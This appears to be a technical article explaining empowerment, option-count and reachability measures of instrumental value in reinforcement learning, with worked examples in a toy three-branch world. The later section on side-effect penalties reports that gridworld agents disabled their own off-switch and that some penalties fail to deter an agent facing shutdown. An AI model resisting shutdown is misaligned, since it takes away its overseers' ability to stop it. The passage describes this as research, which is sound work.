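# Empowerment and Option-Count Rewards as Measures of General Instrumental Value

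## Background: states, values and information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Usually someone chooses the task first, for example by rewarding the agent for scoring points in a game or reaching a goal. Empowerment and option-count rewards come from a smaller line of work on measuring how useful a situation is before anyone has chosen a task. For example, someone with savings and a free afternoon can run many more errands than someone locked in a room. Researchers have proposed formulas for this kind of usefulness, which do not always agree, and some have trained agents using these formulas as rewards, either instead of a task reward or alongside one.

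### States, actions and a small world

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The process is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to every available action in each state.

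Without its reward function, a decision process consists of states and the transitions that actions produce between them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call this a rewardless process in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Any measure of usefulness that does not presuppose a task has to start from it.

All the worked calculations use one toy environment, the three-branch world. The agent begins at Start and can move to Hub, Fork or Passage. Hub leads to four rooms, Fork to two, and Passage to one. Moves always succeed, and the agent cannot wait or turn back. Every room is a terminal state, so the agent stays in the first room it enters.

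Each new task has seven new room rewards, drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent receives a room's reward on every step it spends there, and receives nothing at Start, Hub, Fork or Passage.

### Value functions and critics

The value function of a policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

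$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

In general the reward may depend on both the state and the action, but in the three-branch world it depends only on the state. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Chen and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is 10 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about seven. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69.

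Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the choice of $\gamma$ with a corridor of three cells that gives a reward of 1 for leaving at one end. With $\gamma=0$, only the cell next to the rewarded exit has any value. With $\gamma=1$, walking towards the exit and walking away from it have equal value in the middle cell, because the agent can always turn round later. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.9, for example, makes the agent take the shortest path.

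The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the largest value that any policy achieves from $s$. In the three-branch world with $\gamma=0.9$, a room that gives a reward of $x$ per step is worth $10x$ to an agent standing in it, $9x$ to an agent one step outside, and $8.1x$ to an agent at Start. Suppose the draws for one task are as follows.

| State | Rewards of the rooms behind it | Optimal value | Value when the agent picks a door at random |
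|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Fork | 0.9, 0.4 | 8.1 | 5.85 |
| Passage | 0.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Hub ranks last in this task despite its four doors. The best state depends on the policy. Fork is best for an agent that will choose the right door, and Passage is best for one that opens doors blindly, because no wrong choice is possible there.

An agent in training does not have this table, so it has to estimate values from experience. It usually does this with a critic (also called a value network), a learned function that predicts the discounted future reward from a state under the agent's own policy. In the actor-critic methods that Murphy describes, the policy is the actor, and the critic provides a baseline that makes the actor's learning signal less noisy.

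The common way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate for the old state part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the new state. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0 for Hub and already the correct 6 for the room with reward 0.6. When the agent steps from Hub into that room, it receives no reward, so the target is $0+0.9\times 6=5.4$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for Hub rises from 0 to 0.54, and repeating the step moves it closer to 5.4. This procedure converges to the correct values under suitable conditions if every state has its own table entry, but with a neural network it may not, and it can even diverge.

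The critic predicts reward under the current policy, so if the agent opens doors at random, the critic's estimates will converge to the values in the last column of the table. They will converge to those in the third column only if the agent learns to choose well.

### Occupancy measures

A value mixes two ingredients, where the policy goes and what pays there. The occupancy measure isolates the first. It is the discounted share of future time that a policy spends in each state, starting from a given state:

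$$d^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s'\mid s_0=s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. An agent that goes from Start through Hub into one particular room has, at $\gamma=0.9$, an occupancy of 0.1 at Start, 0.09 at Hub and 0.81 in the room. Weighting each share by the reward of its state and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives back the value:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s'}d^{\pi}(s'\mid s)\,r(s')$$

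For the room with reward 0.6, this comes to $10\times0.81\times0.6=4.86$, the same as $8.1\times0.6$. Turner and colleagues omit the factor $1-\gamma$ and call the result a visit distribution.

The split is useful when rewards change. As *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, the successor representation, a table of expected discounted future visits to each state, lets an agent evaluate its policy under a new reward function without relearning where the policy goes. If the next task cuts that room's reward to 0.2, the agent can calculate the value of the same route from Start as $10\times0.81\times0.2=1.62$ without further exploration. This calculation evaluates the old policy under the new reward but does not identify which policy is now best.

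That requires all the occupancies available from a state. At Hub, each of the four doors gives one occupancy, with a share of 0.1 at Hub and 0.9 in the room behind that door. Choosing doors at random gives weighted averages of these four. Passage has only one occupancy. In any finite process, the occupancies over states and actions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Value is a weighted sum of occupancies, so its maximum always lies at a corner. At Hub, the corners are the occupancies given by the four doors.

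So the optimal value of a state is a maximum over a set that depends only on the environment. The reward function determines only which member of the set is best. When the task is still unknown, only the set is known, so a score for general usefulness must measure how large or varied the set is.

### Instrumental value

Philosophers distinguish the value a thing has for its own sake from its instrumental value, which it has "by virtue of its effects on other things" (EA Forum, *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*). The instrumental value of a state in a decision process is the value it has because of what the agent can reach from it, excluding any reward received in the state itself. The agent receives no reward in Hub, Fork or Passage, so any value these states have is instrumental.

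Some states and actions have instrumental value for many tasks. Turner and colleagues call these convergently instrumental, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that certain things would raise an agent's chances for "a wide range of final goals". They give the example of Atari games, where staying alive helps both an agent that is trying to finish the game and one that is only trying to see new things.

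The three-branch world shows why this happens with no special assumption about goals. The seven room rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, so each room is equally likely to be the best. The best room is behind Hub with probability 4/7 (about 57%), behind Fork with probability 2/7 and behind Passage with probability 1/7. An agent that has to leave Start before it learns the task should therefore go to Hub. The best room will be behind another branch in three tasks out of seven, including the one in the table above.

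The argument depends on the distribution of tasks, as does any claim about general usefulness, even when the distribution is left unstated. If the highest reward were always in Passage's one room, Passage would be the most useful state despite having the fewest doors. Turner and colleagues state that, under a suitable reward function, even an inescapable dead end gets the top score on their own measure.

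A frequency of 4/7 is also only one way to score Hub. It measures how often Hub is the right choice, but not how much the agent loses when it goes elsewhere.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent, from whoever defined the task. An intrinsic reward is a training signal computed from the agent's own behaviour or situation. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain the difference with two students doing mathematics homework, one because the problems are interesting and the other for the grade.

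Designers use intrinsic rewards mainly when the extrinsic reward is rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard test game, the player must make a long sequence of correct moves before earning any reward, and an agent that explores by occasional random moves almost never completes one. An intrinsic reward lets the agent learn before it reaches the extrinsic one. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* notes that designers can combine an intrinsic reward with the task reward or use it with no task.

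Murphy sorts these signals into two types. Knowledge-based signals reward an agent for learning about its environment, for instance with a bonus for states it has seldom visited. Competence-based signals reward it for what it can do, such as reach new goals or master new skills. Either type can backfire when a designer adds it to a task. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent given an extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of scoring.

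In ethics, intrinsic value is the value a thing has "in itself" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*), and instrumental value is its opposite. In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" describes only where the reward signal comes from. An intrinsic reward can therefore be an attempt to measure instrumental value, as rewards built from empowerment and option counts are.

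### Entropy and mutual information

One family of measures comes from information theory and needs two quantities. The entropy of a random outcome $X$ is the average amount of information it takes to settle what the outcome was:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely.

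Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the entropy of $X$ minus the entropy that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

If a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss and is always right, the report removes all uncertainty about the result, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If the friend misreads the coin one time in ten, there is still a 10% chance of tails after a report of heads. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the friend guesses without looking, it is 0. Aubret and colleagues point out that mutual information is symmetric, so the result reveals as much about the report as the report does about the result.

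The coin example carries over to agents if the agent's action replaces the coin and the resulting state replaces the report. Mutual information then measures how much can be learned about the action from the resulting state. Unlike entropy alone, it distinguishes control from unpredictability. At Fork, if an agent picks each door half the time, the entropy over rooms is 1 bit, all of it due to the agent's choice. If a fair lottery picked the room regardless of the agent's action, the entropy would still be 1 bit, but the mutual information between action and room would be zero.

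### Scoring a state before the task is known

The explicit measures all quantify how useful Hub, Fork and Passage are before the agent is given a task. The option count is the number of distinct states the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. (Reinforcement learning also uses "option" in a different sense, for a course of action with its own policy, starting states and stopping rule.) Empowerment is the largest mutual information achievable between the agent's choices and the states that follow. POWER, the measure of Turner and colleagues, is an adjusted average of optimal value over many reward functions. In this simple world, all these measures rank Hub first and Passage last. Their rankings can differ in more complicated worlds, with doors that sometimes fail, outcomes nobody controls and rooms that take longer to reach. One question is how the measures differ and which states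 each ranks higher when they do.

The other concerns agents whose designers never included such a measure. A critic trained only on task reward still has to estimate a value for Hub, which gives no reward itself, so the estimate can only reflect the rewards reachable through its doors. In the table's single task, the correct value ranks Hub last, so it would not resemble a count of doors. A critic trained on many tasks needs estimates that work for all of them, and it might come to approximate empowerment, an option count or average optimal value even though no one designed it to.

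## Empowerment as a channel capacity

Empowerment began in 2005 as an idea about evolution. Populations are small and a single mistake can kill an animal, so a species can adapt only a little through natural selection to each situation it might meet. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested that a general utility function might make up for this limitation. An individual could evaluate the function from its own surroundings, and the function would have the same form for every species.

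Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. More of any of these gives its owner more options. The bacterium lives longer and reaches more places, the chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and the person can afford more activities. Players of the board game Othello use a similar idea called mobility, the number of moves available to them. A plain count of moves is a poor measure of control because two moves may have the same result, and one move may have different results on different occasions. Information theory handles both problems.

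In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summarize the idea with the motto "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In a later overview, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, and they would not decide by imagining their whole lives with and without one.

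### The formula

In information theory, a channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. A telephone line with static is one example. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs achieves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat the world as a channel. The input is the agent's next $n$ actions, and the output is what the agent senses after the last of them. For an agent that senses its state exactly, the $n$-step empowerment of state $s$ is

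$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid S_0=s)$$

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of $n$ actions, with the world's transition probabilities held fixed, so it does not depend on how the agent actually chooses its actions. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" left behind, which is its body.

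Since mutual information is symmetric, one can also write it as the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy that remains once the actions are known:

$$I(A_1,\dots,A_n;S_n\mid s)=H(S_n\mid s)-H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n,s)$$

The entropy of the outcome measures how varied the outcomes are. The entropy that remains once the agent's actions are known measures how unpredictable the outcome still is. A state has high empowerment if the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes from it. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same sensation has zero empowerment.

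### Counting states in a deterministic world

If every action sequence leads to exactly one state, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and only the outcome's entropy is left. The entropy over $N$ states is at most $\log_2 N$, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this by giving each reachable state a probability of $1/N$ and dividing it in any way among the sequences that lead there. So in a deterministic world

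$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\log_2 N_n(s)$$

where $N_n(s)$ is the number of different states in which the agent can end up after $n$ steps. A second button for Fork's left door would therefore add nothing to Fork's empowerment.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's first example is an infinite square grid on which the agent can move in four directions or stand still. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2+2n+1$ cells. The 3,125 possible five-step action sequences lead to only 61 cells, so the five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits, everywhere on the grid.

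The table gives the same calculation for the three-branch world. The last two columns are for a variant in which the agent may also wait in Start, Hub, Fork or Passage.

| State | 1 step | 2 steps | 1 step, with waiting | 2 steps, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.58 | 2.81 | 2 | 3.46 |
| Hub | 2 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Passage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

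Extending the horizon from one step to two does not change empowerment at Hub, Fork or Passage, because the agent enters a room on the first step and cannot leave it. From Start, the agent can reach three states in one step and seven rooms in two, so Start has less empowerment than Hub at a horizon of one step and more at a horizon of two.

In the original world this has no effect on behaviour, since the agent has to move. If waiting is allowed, whether the agent leaves Start depends on the horizon. Suppose it always goes to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment, or stays put if no neighbour has more than its current state. With a one-step horizon it moves from Start to Hub and waits there, but with a two-step horizon it never leaves Start.

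### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Now suppose that each move at Fork has a 10 per cent chance of taking the agent to the wrong room. If it aims for each room half the time, the probabilities are the same as for the friend who misreads a fair coin one time in ten, so the mutual information is again 0.53 bits.

This is also the capacity, because the entropy of the room reached cannot exceed 1 bit, and the uncertainty that remains once the action is known is 0.47 bits however often the agent aims for each room. An agent that aimed for the left room 80 per cent of the time would achieve only 0.36 bits.

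If moves at Hub fail 10 per cent of the time and land in one of the other three rooms at random, the capacity drops from 2 bits to 1.37. This is still higher than the capacity at Fork when Fork's moves never fail. Hub's capacity falls below that level once its moves fail more than about 19 per cent of the time, even though Hub has twice as many doors.

These calculations are short because every action is equally reliable, so equal probabilities are the best choice. When some actions are more reliable than others, the best distribution is not obvious, and researchers usually find it with the 1972 Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Salge and co-authors describe how to apply it to empowerment. For one state, the algorithm runs as follows.

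1. Give every action (or action sequence) a starting probability, usually the same for all. None may be zero, because the later steps only multiply probabilities and cannot revive a zero.
2. Work out the mix of outcomes $q(s')$ that these probabilities produce.
3. For each action, calculate how far its own outcomes differ from that mix, in bits: $d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s')}$. The average of these numbers, weighted by the actions' probabilities, is the current estimate of the empowerment.
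4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate barely changes.

For example, a reliable Fork might also have a lever that sends the agent into one of the two rooms at random. The two doors and the lever each start with a probability of 1/3, which makes the two rooms equally likely. Each door leads to its room with certainty, twice the room's probability in the mix, so $d$ is 1 bit for both doors. The lever leads to each room with the same probability as the mix, so its $d$ is 0. The first estimate is therefore 2/3 of a bit.

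Step 4 doubles the weight of each door and leaves the lever's unchanged. After rescaling, each door has probability 2/5 and the lever has 1/5, which raises the estimate to 4/5. In the next round, the lever's probability falls to 1/9 and the estimate rises to 8/9. As the rounds continue, the lever's probability approaches zero and the estimate approaches 1 bit, the empowerment of Fork without a lever. Adding an action whose result the agent cannot control does not change the score.

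The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible action sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten. For large worlds, researchers train neural networks to estimate empowerment instead.

### Choosing a horizon

The formula leaves several choices to whoever applies it. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues call the time horizon the main free variable.

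Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. At one step, only the walls directly around the agent matter, and the number of reachable cells ranges from 2 to 5. An agent in a tiny closet can have the same score as one in an open field if the closet has room for one step in every direction. At five steps, the range is 11 to 46 cells, and the map begins to show which parts of the maze are well connected. In both cases the score does not depend on anything beyond the horizon. On the open grid, for example, a box that the agent can push has no effect on the agent's five-step empowerment from more than five cells away.

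A very long horizon causes a different problem. If the agent had enough steps to reach every cell of the maze from every other, each cell would score $\log_2 100$, about 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Every state would also score the same if the agent's senses were so detailed that it could perceive every action it had ever taken, because each sequence of actions would then lead to a distinct outcome. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because in their telling the all-powerful gods had to work through limited human fighters in the Trojan War to find anything worth doing.

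The horizon also affects which short-term losses of empowerment are worthwhile. In an example from the 2008 paper, a predator that chases its prey spends energy and time, which lowers its empowerment at first. Catching and eating the prey would let it live longer and do more, so the chase can increase its empowerment only over a long enough horizon.

### Choosing which outcomes count

Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different result. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent itself perceives. Turning a page with the left hand therefore counts as a different result from turning it with the right, because the two feel different to the person doing it, even though the same page ends up open. A patient's ability to make a particular neuron fire does not count if a neurosurgeon can observe the firing but the patient is unaware of it.

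Their experiment with a box shows how much empowerment depends on the agent's sensor. The agent can push the box by walking into it. If the sensor reports only the agent's position, the five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, exactly as without a box. If the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent can take the same actions in both cases, but the second sensor lets it distinguish more of their results. A box that cannot move only blocks paths, so it slightly lowers empowerment in nearby cells, by the same amount whether or not the agent senses it.

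Later work often states explicitly which parts of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to select the components that the agent is meant to control. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and includes only the contents of the agent's inventory in the measure. It leaves out health, hunger and thirst, because control over health includes being able to lower it.

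That is sensible, but choosing to count tools and not hunger brings back some of the judgement that a task-independent measure was supposed to avoid. The choice can also change how states rank. If three of Hub's rooms looked identical to the agent, Hub would have only two distinguishable outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment, the same as Fork.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows when it acts. One can calculate a single value for an agent that does not know which state it is in, or a separate value for each state. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls these context-free and context-dependent empowerment, and points out that an agent needs the context-dependent kind to decide what to do. The average of the context-dependent values is never lower than the context-free value.

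Klyubin and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a Sony AIBO robot dog, which tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, with a book in the way part of the time. Depending on how finely the researchers divided the readings, the robot's empowerment was 0.52 to 2.03 bits without information about the book and 0.61 to 2.15 bits with it. An evolutionary search then looked for the two-state memory that raised empowerment the most, using only the robot's own actions and sensor readings. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find memories that came close to the full gain from that knowledge.

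### Action sequences, policies and the discounted future

Empowerment was originally defined as open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions before observing any of their effects. Closed-loop empowerment allows later actions to depend on what the agent has observed in the meantime.

The difference appears when chance intervenes along the way. Suppose Fork has two buttons, and each time the agent arrives, a coin toss decides which button opens which door. A sign shows the result. If the agent must choose both steps at Start, before it can read the sign, any plan that goes through Fork ends in one of its two rooms at random. The agent can then choose reliably among six results: the four rooms behind Hub, the one behind Passage, and a random room behind Fork. That gives $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. An agent that can read the sign before pressing a button can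 choose any of the seven rooms, which gives $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81 bits.

Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that such feedback would make little difference in most settings and would require much more computation. Recent work mostly includes it anyway. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses directed information, a version of mutual information for processes with feedback, and counts the whole path of states as the outcome instead of only the last one.

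Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, change the original definition in two ways. They replace action sequences with skills, which are policies that react to the current state and that the agent selects by a label $Z$. They also replace the state after exactly $n$ steps with a future state $S_+$ drawn from the occupancy measure, so that the discount factor $\gamma$ takes over the role of the horizon:

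$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{\pi} I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid S_0=s)$$

In the three-branch world without waiting, one can work this out exactly. If the future starts with the next step, an agent leaving Hub is always in a room from then on, and Hub's empowerment is 2 bits for every $\gamma$. An agent leaving Start spends a share $1-\gamma$ of its discounted future in Hub, Fork or Passage, and a share $\gamma$ in a room. A future state drawn from either share reveals the branch that the agent chose, but only a room also reveals the door. If $b$ is the distribution over branches, the largest possible mutual information is therefore

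$$\max_b\big[H(b)+\gamma\,(2b_{\text{Hub}}+b_{\text{Fork}})\big]=\log_2\left(4^{\gamma}+2^{\gamma}+1\right)$$

At $\gamma=0$ this equals the one-step value of 1.58 bits. It is 2.67 at $\gamma=0.9$ and approaches the two-step value of 2.81 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Start overtakes Hub when $\gamma$ is about 0.38. The measure therefore still depends on the horizon with a discount factor, but it changes gradually instead of jumping from one whole number of steps to the next.

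### Potential and effective empowerment

All the values so far measure the most control an agent could exert from a state, but it may exert less. Philippe Capdepuy, an earlier researcher on empowerment, distinguished potential empowerment, the maximum, from effective empowerment, and Ji and colleagues build on his distinction. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular set of skills achieves from a given state, with every label equally likely.

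At Hub, potential empowerment at one step is 2 bits whatever the agent does. Effective empowerment is also 2 bits if four skills each open a different door, but it is 1 bit if two skills open one door and two open another, and zero if all four open the same door. Making the labels equally likely does not restrict what the skills can do. For example, an agent can choose one door 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time by using ten equally likely labels, seven of which lead to the first door. Its effective empowerment is then 1.36 bits.

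The empowerment that a set of skills achieves cannot exceed the potential empowerment of the state where the skills start, so every learned set gives a lower bound on that potential. This bound is useful in worlds too large for an exact calculation. But a low estimate may come from a state with low potential empowerment or from poorly trained skills, and the estimate alone is not enough to tell which.

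The two quantities also reward different behaviour. Ji and colleagues describe a hiker who can climb to a mountain peak and stay there, or start from the peak and walk down one of many trails. Staying at the peak keeps every trail available. An agent rewarded with potential empowerment learns to reach states like the peak. Methods that train a set of skills usually maximise effective empowerment from a fixed starting state, so the agent learns to take different trails down but not to look for a better starting state.

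The distribution that maximises the mutual information can also be confused with the agent's policy. At Start, with a horizon of one step, this distribution gives Hub, Fork and Passage a probability of 1/3 each, but an agent that wants the most empowered next state always goes to Hub. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that the distribution describes what the agent could do and differs from the one that governs its behaviour. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) uses one distribution to estimate empowerment and a separate policy to seek it.

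The best-known early demonstration of empowerment-seeking is the pole-balancing experiment in the 2008 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, which the agent can push left or right. The researchers scored each situation by its ten-step empowerment, with the final angle of the pole as the outcome. When the pole starts from rest and leans too far, the score drops abruptly to zero because the pole will fall whatever the agent does. At every step the agent made the push that led to the highest expected score, and it kept the pole upright without any reward for balancing.

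Some states in which the pole leans to one side but is swinging back score up to 0.07 bits higher than the upright pole, because slightly more final angles are within reach. The agent cannot get into these states through its own pushes, so its behaviour settles around the upright position. The calculation also depended on a model of the cart that let the researchers restart from any state and try all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes. An agent also needs a way to reach high-scoring states, which the scores do not provide.

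Empowerment-seeking agents can also fail to use the options they have. In the three-branch world with waiting, the one-step agent stays in Hub forever, since every room has zero empowerment, even the one with the highest reward. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment-maximising agent will not seek out a goal state that has low empowerment. To take an example from the 2008 paper, a designer who wants the pole to fall to the right should not expect such an agent to drop it. But an agent that has kept the pole upright can easily drop it to the right if asked, whereas one that starts with a fallen pole cannot raise it.

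## Counting reachable states and rewarding coverage

Researchers have also built rewards that are simpler than empowerment. Some depend on how many states the agent can reach or how varied its possible paths are, and others are higher when the agent visits states it has rarely visited.

### Option counts and reachability

The option count of a state is the number of distinct states that the agent can reach from it within $n$ steps:

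$$C_n(s)=\Big|\big\{s' : \max_{\pi}P^{\pi}(s_t=s'\text{ for some }1\le t\le n\mid s_0=s)>0\big\}\Big|$$

With $n=1$, Hub has a count of 4, Fork 2 and Passage 1. Start has a count of 3 for one step and 10 for two, because the two-step count includes Hub, Fork and Passage as well as the seven rooms. Two-step empowerment depends only on where the agent is after the second step, so only the rooms matter.

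Mobility in Othello is a count of this kind. A program described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) used mobility as one of its features and learned to seek many moves for itself and few for its opponent.

A count has no degrees. A state next door adds 1, and so does a state that the agent reaches only at the last step or by a lucky accident. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a graded version. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

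$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. This is the optimal value of a task that pays 1 on arrival at $y$ and nothing else. At $\gamma_r=0.9$, the reachability of Hub from Start is 0.9 and that of each room is 0.81. At $\gamma_r=1$, time no longer matters, and $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to $y$. Adding up the reachability of every state gives a graded option count.

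### Penalties for closing off options

Krakovna and colleagues wanted to prevent side effects. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase that stands in the way, because nothing in its reward mentions vases. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the task reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

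A simple choice for $d$ is $1-R(s;s')$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Its flaw is that any irreversible step costs the maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

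Suppose that the agent in the three-branch world can wait at Start, that waiting is the baseline, and that $\gamma_r=1$. Moving to Hub makes 6 of the 11 states permanently unreachable: Start, Fork, Passage and the three rooms behind Fork and Passage. Moving to Fork makes 8 states unreachable, and moving to Passage makes 9 unreachable. The penalties are therefore 0.55, 0.73 and 0.82, whereas the simpler measure gives 1 in all three cases.

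Relative reachability also depends on which states the agent loses. If someone replaced Hub's four rooms with four others, its empowerment would still be 2 bits, but the penalty would include four lost rooms. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues argue that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects, such as when an agent destroys one object but gains access to another.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. In one gridworld (a small world made of square cells), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and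 put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removed both incentives.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachability with the ability to pursue other goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

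where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the optimal value of taking action $a$ and then pursuing an auxiliary reward function $i$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The researchers drew the auxiliary rewards at random between 0 and 1 for each state, like the room rewards in the three-branch world.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. Across three of them, an ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner from which nothing could move it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent that planned ahead with the penalty avoided these side effects and the unwanted behaviour in the other two worlds. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. They conclude that the ability to pursue one goal correlates with the ability to pursue others. General instrumental value depends on such a correlation, but five small worlds are weak evidence that it holds widely.

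The absolute value in the formula penalizes gaining options as much as losing them. A penalty on losses alone does not deter an agent about to be shut down from disabling its off-switch, because doing so increases its future options. Since gains are also penalized, the penalty does not encourage an agent to seek out states like Hub. It can even discourage finishing the task, because ending an episode closes off every auxiliary goal. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal.

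Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation needs only a set of learned value functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on it by replacing those value functions with arbitrary scores and adjusting $\lambda$ during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

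*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) raises the objection to both penalties that a state may remain accessible only because someone else makes it accessible. If an assistant at Hub always chose the door, all four rooms could still be accessible even though the agent's own choice made no difference.

### Causal entropic forces

Other measures use the entropy of future paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, took the idea from physics, where systems tend to drift towards conditions that they can realise in more ways. They applied it to futures. If a system is now in state $x(0)$, its causal path entropy is the entropy of all the paths $x(t)$ it might follow over the next $\tau$ units of time, and the force pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

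$$S_c(X,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t),\qquad F=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c$$

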